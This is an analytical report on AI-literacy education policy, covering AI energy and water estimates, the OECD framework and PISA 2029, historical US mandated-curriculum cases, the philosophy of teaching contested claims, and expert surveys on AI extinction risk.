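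One of the 19 competences in the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is "Compare how AI systems consume energy and natural resources". At the basic level, pupils recognise that AI systems need resources, for instance by listing the classroom devices that need charging and cooling. Intermediate pupils describe different kinds of environmental impact, such as hardware production, data centre construction, water use and energy intensity. Advanced pupils analyse how the choices of individuals and companies affect the total impact, and research the effects of data centres on different communities.

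The framework also lists knowledge statements, one of which concerns resources. In the German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the statement is that AI needs considerable energy, raw materials and water, and that the energy and infrastructure behind it add to carbon emissions. The long-term effect on sustainability goals, good or bad, depends largely on how people introduce and use AI. The drafters cite three sources, including the United Nations Environment Programme. Neither the statement nor a box about environmental effects on the same page gives figures in watt-hours or millilitres, or a comparison with a web search.

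This is a claim, since the drafters present the list as knowledge that pupils need. But the evidence supports it well, and "considerable" is so vague that no plausible revision of the per-query figures would make the claim false. For the same reason, pupils learn little from it about whether ten questions a day matter.

Teachers who want to be more specific will have to find the numbers themselves, and one of the suggested activities shows how much depends on which numbers they choose. Intermediate pupils make an article, podcast or video comparing the energy used to train a large AI model with household or individual energy use. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took as much electricity as 4,000 to 5,000 American homes use in a year. Divided among the model's messages, that is about as much electricity per message as seven seconds of television. A class could use the first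 comparison to make an alarming piece or the second to make a reassuring one, and both would be accurate. Pupils learn more from the activity if they have to make both.

The word "compare" in the title creates another difficulty, because pupils can't reliably compare one company's chatbot with another's from the few figures that companies have released. They can compare a short typed answer with a generated video, because the published estimates for the two are far enough apart to be informative.

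In the box on environmental effects, the drafters suggest that people deciding whether to use AI should ask if a less resource-intensive alternative exists. That is a sensible question about video, but for typed questions the alternative can use more electricity. A 50-watt laptop uses about 0.8 Wh in a minute, and a data centre uses 0.3 Wh for a short chatbot answer, so a pupil who avoids the chatbot by searching the web for an extra minute will probably use more.

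The drafters were less cautious about what AI systems are. At the basic level of another competence, pupils "know" that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding". According to a further knowledge statement in the German edition, AI can simulate emotions, ethical and critical thinking, and originality but does not have them. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether a system that solves unfamiliar problems understands them, partly because they define understanding differently and partly because the systems keep changing. The word "authentic" makes the claim harder to test, because a sceptic can call any performance inauthentic. At the intermediate level, the same competence has a safer version, in which pupils examine the myth that "AI understands like humans". Teachers can support that lesson with plenty of evidence that AI systems work differently from humans.

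So a state that adopted the whole framework would take on a claim requirement, though one about AI's abilities rather than its water use. None of the seven measures in the table would require a state to adopt the whole framework.

### The PISA test in 2029

PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, compares the skills of 15-year-olds. In 2029 it will test media and AI literacy for the first time. ACER, the Australian research body that will run the round, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. The test could give the framework more influence than a voluntary document usually has. The OECD publishes both the test and the framework, and the PISA Governing Board approved the framework on its behalf in April 2026. FutureEd already presents the test as a reason for American states to act, since their pupils will be ranked against others.

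*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) contains the first draft of the plan for the test. It divides media and AI literacy into five competences: reflecting and acting ethically, accessing and using, analysing and evaluating, participating and collaborating, and creating. The expert group wants analysing and creating to take a quarter of the test time each, and the other three to share the rest. Environmental matters come under acting ethically, where a strong pupil shows "advanced understanding of practices to safeguard privacy and sustainability". The word "sustainability" appears in lists beside privacy and reputation, and none of the sample tasks is about energy or water. Even if the final version keeps the word, sustainability will probably count for very little in a pupil's score.

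That may be fortunate, because a test needs right answers. In one sample task, "To Use AI or Not?", pupils choose the situations in which they would use a chatbot. Examiners who gave credit for refusing on environmental grounds would have to assume some figure for the harm, and a pupil who had read the metered estimates could lose marks for a better-informed answer.

Other sample tasks would suit the disputed figures well. In "Lateral Reading", pupils compare several sources to judge how far they agree, how good they are and who paid for them. A pupil who did this with the 3 Wh claim might find that three institutions were repeating one calculation. In "Reality and Modelling", pupils decide whether a representation is a useful simplification or a misleading one, and a per-query figure can be either. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues also warn that accurate information can mislead if readers think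 it "more conclusive than it really is". These tasks test skills, so examiners would not have to decide how much water a chatbot uses.

The OECD will revise the draft after trials. Like the framework, it includes the disputed claim that large language models do not "understand" the information they process. Catherine Adams of the University of Alberta belonged to both expert groups, but that is not needed to explain the overlap between the documents, because the framework, according to the draft, informs its account of AI skills.

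### Who fills in the content

Critics of broad wording can argue that legislators have left the most important decision to others. "AI literacy" has no fixed meaning, so whoever supplies the definition and the materials decides whether pupils learn about water shortages or only about writing better prompts. Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in teaching only prompts. 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund ‘AI Literacy’ in Schools* describes a bill in the U.S. Senate, the LIFT AI Act, that would fund research on AI curricula and teaching materials. The bill's definition of AI literacy covers using AI effectively, interpreting its outputs critically, solving problems and mitigating "potential risks". All of these concern a person's own use of AI, which is narrower than California's "implications". A curriculum could follow the bill's definition faithfully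 and never mention a data centre's demand on a town's reservoir, which a pupil can't mitigate by using a chatbot well.

There is stronger evidence that companies want to influence the content than that they control it. Under the Senate bill, the grants would go to universities and non-profit organisations after a competitive review. CodeAI, the education organisation formerly called Code.org, managed the work on the European and OECD framework, from research to drafting. But the German edition names twelve outside experts, only one of whom worked for a technology company, the computer maker Lenovo. She left in March 2025, before the first draft appeared. Hawaii's council would have transferred power much more directly, but that bill failed. In Connecticut, a public board must create a teacher-training academy, which must consult teachers' unions. In North Carolina, a public university writes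 the training.

Companies probably gain more influence from schools' lack of time. Connecticut's districts had about three months between the signing of the act and the start of the school year in which it applied. McCarthy expected most of them to build on lessons they already had, and a teacher who needed something new would use whatever was free and ready. OpenAI's page for educators is free and ready to use, and no state official has to check it for omissions first.

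Defenders of broad wording can reply that specific wording would be worse. Suppose Connecticut's legislators had written the bill in January 2025 and required schools to teach a specific figure for AI's electricity use. They would probably have chosen the claim that an AI query uses ten times as much electricity as a web search. Epoch AI published a much lower estimate a month later, but every school in the state would still be legally required to teach the older figure until the legislature changed the law. Under the actual act, a district can stop teaching it immediately.

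The reply is convincing about disputed numbers, but it doesn't resolve the critics' complaint, because districts that are free to correct a wrong figure quickly are also free to keep teaching it for years or to skip the subject. As summarised in the table, none of the state laws makes anyone responsible for checking lessons against the evidence. North Carolina's biennial update comes closest, but its stated purpose is to keep up with the technology.

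The two sides also confuse how precisely a law names its subject with whether it states facts about that subject. A legislature could require lessons on AI's use of energy and water, name a public body to choose the materials, and make anyone who advises that body declare their financial interests. These clauses contain no numbers that could go out of date, and together they would answer most of the critics' objections. The drawback is that every named topic takes time from another, and legislators who named energy and water would soon hear from people who wanted deepfakes, jobs or copyright added.

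Ithaka S+R's *Draft Environmental AI Literacy Framework* (2026) shows what such lessons might contain. Ithaka S+R is a research organisation that works mainly with universities and libraries, and part of its draft covers how people measure AI's environmental effects and interpret the results. The draft treats keeping up with new estimates as essential. A school board would have to simplify the material for younger pupils, but pupils who had learned why Google's estimate of five drops of water differs from the *Post*'s estimate of a bottle would be able to interpret later estimates too.

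## Earlier laws that prescribed contested lessons

None of the recent state laws on AI education requires schools to teach a particular fact about AI, so nobody can yet observe the effects of such a requirement. But American legislatures have told schools what to say about sex, drugs and social media. Congress required some federally funded sex-education courses to teach a claim that nobody had proved, and some of these courses also taught falsehoods. Federally required drug lessons were based on a broadly true claim, but the most popular programme barely affected drug use. Florida now requires lessons on the harms of social media, though researchers still dispute how large those harms are.

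### The abstinence definition of 1996

In its 1996 welfare reform, Congress offered states $50 million a year for "abstinence education" and defined the term in eight lettered points (U.S. Code, 2011). Under point C, programmes had to teach that abstinence is "the only certain way" to avoid pregnancy outside marriage, which is close to true by definition. Under point D, they had to teach that monogamy within marriage is "the expected standard of human sexual activity", which is a value judgement worded like a fact. Point E required them to teach that sex outside marriage "is likely to have harmful psychological and physical effects".

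Point E was an unproven empirical claim about causes. Distress and early sex may go together because distress leads to sex, or because something else leads to both. The wording covered couples in their thirties as well as 14-year-olds, so evidence of harm to the teenagers would not have proved the claim.

According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, federal guidelines let programmes emphasise some of the eight points more than others but not contradict any of them. A teacher could therefore skip point E but could not tell a class that the evidence for it was weak. SIECUS (2018), which campaigns for comprehensive sex education, reports that every state except California accepted the money at some time.

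The same definition governed a larger federal scheme, SPRANS, which paid community organisations directly. In the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Content of Federally Funded Abstinence-Only Education Programs* (2004), Democratic staff working for Representative Henry Waxman examined every curriculum that at least five of the scheme's 100 grant recipients had listed, 13 in all. They found major errors in 11, which 69 recipients in 25 states planned to use. No federal office had checked the content, because applicants had to submit only a table of contents or a short summary.

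Some errors were simple, such as teaching that a child gets 24 chromosomes from each parent instead of 23. Others came from misread statistics. A federal table showed that 41 per cent of teenage girls with HIV had caught it through heterosexual contact, but one publisher relabelled it so that it implied 41 per cent of heterosexual teenage girls had HIV. Another curriculum taught that condoms fail to prevent HIV about 31 per cent of the time, a figure from a 1993 analysis that the federal health department had publicly rejected in 1997. The scheme's rules probably encouraged such errors, because they allowed programmes to mention contraceptives only to describe how often they fail.

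The staff also found that one teacher's guide misused a study to support a claim of psychological harm. The study had found that sexually active girls were six times as likely to attempt suicide, and the guide presented suicide as a possible result of depression after a break-up. The researchers had written that they were not suggesting that early sex was the cause. Greenberg found the same kind of misuse in the papers on muscle disease.

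Waxman was a political opponent of the programme. Pardue (2004), in *Waxman Report Is Riddled with Errors and Inaccuracies*, replied for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the staff had misstated the effectiveness of abstinence education and the risks of early sex. That complaint does not affect the findings on chromosomes or the HIV table, which anyone can check. More seriously, the staff did not review ordinary sex-education materials, so their count cannot show that abstinence courses were worse than others. The definition's eight points did not force publishers into error, since the two curricula without major errors had to follow them too.

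### The randomised trial

Congress authorised a scientific evaluation in 1997, and the research company Mathematica carried it out for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Researchers randomly assigned children in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi to an abstinence programme or a control group. Four to six years later they surveyed 2,057 of them, when their average age was 16.5. The table gives the main results from HHS's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*.

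| Outcome | Programme group (1,209) | Control group (848) |
|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Had not had sex in the past year | 56% | 55% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had it | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Had sex in the past year without always using a condom | 21% | 21% |
| Believed that condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed that condoms never prevent herpes or HPV | 23% | 15% |
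| Knew that birth control pills never prevent HIV | 73% | 69% |

Only the differences in the last three rows are statistically significant. The lessons did not delay sex or, as some critics had feared, increase unprotected sex. They did leave a few more pupils wrongly believing that condoms never prevent HIV, and a few more knowing that pills never do. Pupils may have learned one general message, that contraception does not stop disease, and applied it to both.

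HHS's *Report Released on Four Title V Abstinence Education Programs* (2007) notes that the researchers tested four of the more than 700 programmes that received the money, so others may have worked better. But each of the four offered more than 50 hours of contact, a lot for this kind of programme, so they probably didn't fail because of too little teaching.

The trial measured whether the lessons changed behaviour, not whether sex outside marriage is harmful, as point E claimed. Lessons can succeed or fail at changing behaviour whether or not their claims are true, so testing point E would have required a second study, which Congress did not order.

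Despite that result, Congress funded the programme again in 2010 with the same definition and added a $375 million programme for comprehensive sex education, according to Education Week (2010). Most grantees of the newer programme must copy courses that have already changed behaviour related to teenage pregnancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Teen Pregnancy* (2020). Congress thus set a standard of evidence for the newer programme but still prescribed a claim for the older one to teach. By 2020 it had renamed the older programme Sexual Risk Avoidance Education.

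### "Medically accurate" clauses

Many states have instead adopted an accuracy standard, a clause that requires lessons to match a named source of expert judgement. In California, Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a bill containing one, and his successor, Gray Davis, signed a similar bill in 1999. The Guttmacher Institute quotes the definition that Wilson objected to, which required information to be supported by research and "recognized as accurate and objective by leading medical, psychological, psychiatric, and public health organizations".

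The clause contains no medical facts, so a school can correct a lesson as soon as the medical organisations change their advice. Opponents understood that the most important question was who would decide what is accurate, and they argued that the bill could lead to all teaching that promotes abstinence being labelled inaccurate. The clause also does not specify which organisations are "leading" or what a teacher should do when they disagree. For example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, both leading bodies, reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate.

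Surveys differ on how many states require sex education to be medically accurate. A Boston University survey of laws, court decisions and regulations found that 42 states require at least one sex-education topic and that 19 of them require medical accuracy (The Independent, *Only a third of US states*, 2025). Five of the 19 require it only for particular topics (IFLScience, *Only 19 US States Require School Sex Education To Be Medically Accurate*). *The State of Sex Education in the USA in 2025* (Mendelson, 2025), which uses Guttmacher's data, reports that 26 of the 36 states that require sex education also require medical accuracy. Since the surveys also differ on how many states require the subject at all, they probably apply different tests for what counts as a requirement.

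There is much less evidence on whether schools obey these laws. SIECUS (2025), which grades states on their sex-education laws, wrote that enforcement "varies locally" and that it hoped eventually to analyse what districts do. A state can therefore earn a good grade for its clause while its schools use outdated leaflets. A clause that names who decides what is medically accurate does not by itself assign anyone to check the lessons.

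Legislators can also repeal medical-accuracy requirements or bypass them, since a general duty to be accurate offers little protection against a later, more specific duty to show a particular video. SIECUS reports that lawmakers in several states have worked with the anti-abortion group Live Action to require lessons on fetal development, and that the group promotes an animation, "Meet Baby Olivia", for these lessons. SIECUS opposes these laws and calls the animation medically inaccurate. *RWB Salon* (2025), from the campaign group Red Wine & Blue, lists the repeal of medical-accuracy requirements among the trends in state bills.

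### Drug education and D.A.R.E.

In September 1989 the first Bush administration proposed that schools teach pupils to refuse drugs, because such training takes a "firm moral stand that using drugs is wrong", as Education Week (1989) reported. That December, in the *Drug-Free Schools and Communities Act Amendments of 1989*, Congress required school districts to teach pupils that using illicit drugs is "wrong and harmful" as a condition of federal funding. This lesson combined a value judgement, that drug use is wrong, with an empirical claim, that it is harmful. The empirical claim is broadly true but does not specify a drug, dose or size of risk.

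The programme that spread fastest in these years was D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), which the Los Angeles police and school district had created in 1983. A uniformed police officer taught 17 weekly lessons to pupils of about ten or eleven. *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) reports that D.A.R.E. was the only programme Congress named in the original 1986 act. *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994) describes a survey of school districts in which 52 per cent used it.

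A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. Ennett and colleagues used eight evaluations, each with a control group and roughly 500 to 2,000 pupils, and rejected ten others as too weak or unsuitable. They converted every result into an effect size, the difference between the two groups as a fraction of the usual spread between pupils. They treated effect sizes below 0.15 as small and those above 0.30 as strong.

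Immediately after the course, the average effect on knowledge about drugs was 0.42. The average effect on drug use was 0.06, and the eight studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. If pupils' scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.42 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and an effect of 0.06 to about the 52nd. Of the effects on drug use, only the one on tobacco was statistically significant. Programmes in which pupils practised refusing drugs with one another did better.

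D.A.R.E.'s weak results may partly reflect how its effects were measured. Few children of ten or eleven use drugs, so even an excellent course could not have reduced use by much immediately, and there were too few long-term studies to combine. Ringwalt and colleagues add that researchers may have supervised the rival programmes more closely. D.A.R.E. introduced a revised course with more participation in 1994, but Pan and Bai (2009) combined 20 studies in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* and still found a "less than small" effect on drug use.

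In the survey, however, 63 per cent of district coordinators, who ran the lessons, rated D.A.R.E.'s effects on students as very satisfactory, compared with 23 per cent for other drug programmes. Congress had required every district to review the effectiveness of its own programme every two years, and a district that relied on such impressions would have concluded that D.A.R.E. worked. A drafter who wants an honest review has to specify what the reviewers must measure and probably should not let the people who chose the programme review it.

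An accuracy standard would not have helped either, because pupils did learn facts from D.A.R.E. Most drug education relies on facts. *Skill vs. Disposition*, a 2025 paper on drug prevention, cites a review of 42 curricula, of which 90.5 per cent included information about drugs and only 45.2 per cent taught pupils how to refuse them.

When Congress replaced the law in 1994, it kept the "wrong and harmful" message but barred the Secretary of Education from prescribing specific curricula. According to the conservative campaign group Eagle Forum, the message did not reach every classroom. The group complained in 2000 that most of the funded programmes taught drug use as a matter of personal choice. That is one side's reading of the lessons, but SIECUS, which has very different politics, makes a similar complaint about local enforcement of sex-education laws.

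### Florida's lessons on social media

Florida has required lessons on social media for pupils in grades 6 to 12 since July 2023. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2023-36* (2023) first requires a topic, "the social, emotional, and physical effects of social media". It then lists what the lessons must include, beginning with "the negative effects of social media on mental health, including addiction" and later adding "how social media manipulates behavior". A teacher can't teach "the negative effects" without accepting that they exist, so the clause in effect requires teaching a claim.

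As filed, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 379* (2023) required lessons on both the harms of social media and "the advantages of social media use", though only a short list of advantages, such as building a career and sharing information with family and friends. Legislators dropped the advantages before passing the bill. A Florida Legislature staff analysis from the same session stated that social media can have both positive and negative effects on children's health. The enacted list "need not be limited to" the harms, so teachers may add benefits but don't have to.

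The wording became more one-sided as officials passed it on. The statute uses semicolons to separate the mental-health item from the others. The Florida Department of Education's online guide, *Effects of Social Media*, presents the whole list as examples of negative effects on mental health, including "how to maintain personal security", which is a skill rather than an effect.

The evidence available in 2023 supported a weaker claim than "the negative effects" suggests. The Surgeon General's 2023 statement, issued two weeks after the governor signed the law, mentioned benefits as well as risks. Heavy users tend to report more depression, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, and a survey that measures both at the same time can't show which came first. The two sides were still arguing in 2026, in the appeal over Colorado's warning notices. The court filings are poor evidence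 about teenage psychology, but they show that Florida's schools are teaching one side of an unresolved dispute.

Florida's claim is easier to defend than point E of the abstinence definition. It does not include the word "likely", and some children clearly suffer from bullying or compulsive use, so new research is unlikely to show that it is completely false. But it leaves out how many children are affected, how badly, and how many benefit. A medical-accuracy clause might not catch these omissions, because each sentence in a lesson could still be accurate. The legislature only "encouraged" the state board to pursue assessment, so Florida may never learn whether the lessons change how pupils use social media.

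### Where the comparison with AI fails

An accuracy standard works for health lessons because health risks change slowly. Medical bodies can take several years to agree on how well condoms prevent HIV, and their answer will still apply when they finish. But the energy Google uses per prompt fell 33-fold in one year, so a school that deferred in good faith to an official body could still teach an outdated figure.

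Disputes about chatbots' electricity use are also easier to settle because companies can meter their own servers, and much of the disagreement would end if they published more data. Disputes about sex education and mental health persist even when researchers have plenty of data. No instrument can show, for example, how a particular teenager would have felt without social media.

Some mistakes also harm pupils more than others. A teenager who believes that condoms never prevent HIV may stop using them. One who believes that every chatbot answer uses a bottle of water may avoid a useful tool or worry about the wrong part of a household's environmental footprint, but is unlikely to be seriously harmed. The lower risk makes errors about AI's water use more tolerable and weakens the case for prescribing a figure.

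D.A.R.E. is the closest parallel, since pupils could learn accurate facts about data centres and not change their behaviour. But Congress wanted fewer children to use drugs, so researchers knew what to measure. A legislature that orders lessons on AI's energy use might want pupils to use chatbots less, choose shorter tasks or understand a planning dispute in their town. Researchers cannot run an equivalent of the abstinence trial until the legislature chooses its aim.

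## When to teach a claim as settled and when as open

Congress's definition of abstinence education required teachers to present an unproven claim as fact. Teachers can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a question as open after the evidence has settled it. Philosophers of education have proposed several rules for deciding whether to teach a claim as settled or open. Under those rules, a teacher would treat some of the best-known claims about AI quite differently.

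### The epistemic criterion

A teacher who wants pupils to believe a claim, or to reject it, is teaching it directively. A teacher who wants them to understand the claim and the arguments about it, and leaves the belief to them, is teaching it non-directively. In 1981 the British philosopher Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand, another British philosopher, defended this rule in 2008 and called it the epistemic criterion. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, draws Hand's case for it from two articles. In outline, it has five steps:

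1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and willing to think and act rationally.
2. A rational person believes a claim when the evidence for it is decisive, and otherwise keeps an open mind.
3. If a teacher stays neutral on a claim with decisive evidence because some people reject it, pupils learn that agreement justifies a belief and evidence does not.
4. If a teacher persuades pupils of a claim without decisive evidence, something other than the evidence must have done part of the work. Hand calls this indoctrination.
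5. Teachers should therefore teach a claim directively when only one view of it is reasonable, and non-directively when more than one is.

Tillson thinks the third and fourth steps are too strong. Drawing on the philosophers Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, he objects that pupils who hear no verdict may simply conclude that they are meant to work out the answer, as in a maths lesson. A teacher can also persuade pupils honestly with good but inconclusive reasons. Tillson still wants teachers to follow Hand's rule where a false belief would seriously harm a pupil, as with smoking and cancer. He imagines a dying smoker who learns the probable cause of the disease from a doctor, asks why nobody mentioned it before, and is told it was because the smoker never asked.

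Tillson also objects that Hand defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention, which others cannot see. He suggests looking at what teachers do, such as which answers they mark wrong. That version is more useful to a school board because the board can check mark schemes.

### Two rival criteria

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a student's guide to one of Hand's articles, reports Hand's objection that this "lets in too much", since some people even deny that the Earth is round. The criterion can also miss questions that should be treated as open. Luccioni and colleagues found that journalists rarely questioned the 3 Wh figure, so a teacher who looked for disagreement in the press might have taught a poor estimate as settled.

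Under the political criterion, a question is open if the state's public values, such as its commitment to basic rights, neither support nor oppose an answer. The rationale is that schools in a free society should not steer citizens on private matters. Hand replies that this confuses persuading people with forcing them. The state should not force anyone to eat vegetables, for example, but schools can reasonably encourage it. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that limiting lessons to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

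The political criterion was made for moral questions and works badly for measurements. Public values can't settle how many millilitres of water a chatbot uses, so every such figure would count as open. If the criterion's supporters reply that they never meant it for facts, they need another rule for facts.

### Objections to the epistemic criterion

Critics ask who decides which views are reasonable. In 2007 Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach pupils that such acts are morally acceptable. Someone who found one of the arguments convincing would reply that Hand had just ruled against it. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but argues that they will often mistake a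 controversial standard for an uncontroversial one.

Hand's defence is that a teacher with the better argument has no need to coerce pupils. That is true, but it assumes the teacher has correctly identified the better argument. Tillson's answer is more practical for factual claims. Teachers should follow the experts, because they cannot weigh the evidence in every field but can find out what the experts agree on. This is harder for moral questions, where it is unclear who the experts are.

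Warnick and Smith would let teachers state a view on any question, as long as they give reasons and invite disagreement. Hand replies that teachers either intend to persuade or do not, and that those who do not may still say what they think. Tillson worries that a teacher who used the same tentative tone for everything would make the existence of dinosaurs sound as doubtful as the cause of their extinction. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) reviews eighteen years of objections and still defends the criterion.

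Expert opinion also changes. Darwin was right before most biologists agreed with him, and a school that waited for consensus would have taught evolution late. Tillson accepts this delay because he thinks expert agreement is what entitles a teacher to speak with confidence. He adds that teachers should admit even the best-supported claims could be wrong. Waiting for consensus would have worked well for AI's electricity use, because a careful teacher in 2024 would have presented de Vries's 3 Wh figure as a guess.

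People can also make a settled question look open. Tillson points out that asking a class "do vaccinations cause autism?" suggests that experts still doubt the answer. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel finds that the behavioural and political criteria both fail for conspiracy theories. The epistemic criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because such theories also raise existential and social problems that evidence does not solve. AI's resource use raises a different problem, because a company can keep the question open by publishing no measurements, and a teacher who follows the epistemic criterion then has to present it as open. An honest teacher would also tell pupils why the question is open and who could settle it.

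### Evolution, climate and false balance

A law can create false balance without containing a false statement, as American legislatures have shown. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach "creation science" too. Opponents of evolution then turned to subtler measures, and the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, popularised the slogan "teach the controversy". Louisiana's Science Education Act of 2008 lets teachers use supplementary materials to help pupils critique scientific theories, and gives evolution, the origins of life, global warming and human cloning as examples. Tennessee's 2012 law protects teachers who discuss the scientific strengths and weaknesses of theories in the same four areas.

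Critical thinking about theories is a good aim, and neither law requires anyone to deny evolution. But by singling out evolution and global warming, legislators implied that scientists doubt these more than, say, the germ theory of disease. Human cloning is different because the dispute is mostly about whether people should do it, and reasonable people disagree about that.

The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disagreements among experts from disagreements between experts and much of the public. The disputes over evolution and human-caused warming are between experts and much of the public. Under the behavioural criterion both topics are open, and the Louisiana law looks fair. Under the epistemic criterion both are settled, though each field still has open questions, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would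 cause. A teacher can present human-caused warming as a fact and give a range for how much warming to expect.

Tillson doubts that pupils can usefully judge theories like special relativity for themselves. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, he writes, that shows only that the theory is beyond the class. AI's water use is easier, because pupils can check the bottle figure with two or three multiplications.

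### Four claims about AI

The table applies the three criteria to four common claims.

| Claim | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answer uses a bottle of water | Open, because people still repeat and dispute it | Open, because no public value settles it | Settled as false for an ordinary answer; the true amount is open |
| A short typed question uses a few tenths of a watt-hour | Open, because many articles still give 3 Wh | Open | Settled, if the teacher gives the date and the task |
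| Using chatbots weakens thinking | Open | Open | Open, though a narrower claim has good support |
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction | Open | Open | Open |

The epistemic criterion is the only one under which any of the four claims count as settled. Even Ren has dropped the bottle figure for ordinary chatbot answers, so a teacher who staged a debate between it and the five-drop figure would repeat Louisiana's mistake. But the dispute between about 1 ml and Ren's 15 ml is real, and pupils should hear both sides.

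A claim about how much water an AI prompt uses has to specify the task. Hausfather estimated that one prompt to a coding agent used 150 Wh, which at the *Post*'s rate of 3.7 litres per kWh comes to about 555 ml. On that rough estimate, the claim that a prompt uses a bottle of water is false for a typed question but about right for one heavy user's agent. A teacher should therefore mark "a bottle of water" wrong only if the question asked about a short chatbot answer.

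### Whether chatbots weaken thinking

Much of the public argument about chatbots and thinking goes back to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a four-month study that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. Its 54 participants wrote essays while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. For three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

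The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These effects did not fully disappear when the group later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called these effects "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the study's ambition but think its conclusions go too far. They calculate that a comparison of this kind would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80 per cent chance would require about 100. Some of the results on essay topics are based on only two to four essays per group. The MIT researchers also reported one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places.

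The critics' strongest point is that people who used a search engine quoted their essays just as well as people who used no tool did. If handing over part of the work always built up cognitive debt, the search-engine group should have done worse. Quoting one's own sentence is also a poor test of understanding, and weaker brain connectivity may reflect attention or motivation. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people remember less of an essay a chatbot helped them write, but weak evidence that chatbots damage thinking in general.

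Later writers have been less careful. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper about programming with AI, describes cognitive debt as "demonstrated experimentally" in AI-assisted writing, probably relying on the same 54-person study. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers also use the term for a programming team's loss of shared understanding, which an EEG can't measure.

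*PAUSE* (2026) summarises a much larger study that provides better evidence. Researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The study's size and supervised tests are strengths, but a comparison over time cannot fully separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes in those years. The students also lost knowledge of particular material, which is different from losing the ability to think.

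A teacher can say with some confidence that pupils tend to learn less from exercises when they let a chatbot do them. It is still an open question whether regular use weakens a person's thinking more broadly. Schools can tell pupils to write their own essays before that question is settled, because the narrower claim is reason enough.

### Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction

No measurement can yet settle the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and "could" covers anything from a remote possibility to a likely outcome. The usual evidence is expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One version of a question asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered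 that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A worksheet that reported "experts see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" would be wrong, because the question also covered humans surviving without control of their future.

Critics dispute the survey's method more than its arithmetic. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher van Erven complains that the scenarios don't make clear what the AI can do and when. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers to name their greatest worry, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. More chose malicious use, misuse, misinformation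 or jobs.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give AI a 5 per cent chance of ending human control and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But either sample could be skewed. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3 per cent of those invited. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had replies from 15 per cent. According to its *FAQ*, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else, so it is unlikely that worried researchers skewed the result by responding at a higher rate.

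Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts who answered in May and June estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Extinction would require far more deaths, so their estimates for it should be lower.

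Informed people's estimates of the risk range from near zero to well above 10 per cent, so under the epistemic criterion the question is open. Teachers can still present the survey results as fact, including that 68 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A pupil should lose marks for writing that most AI researchers expect extinction, but not for arguing that the risk is negligible or that it is serious.

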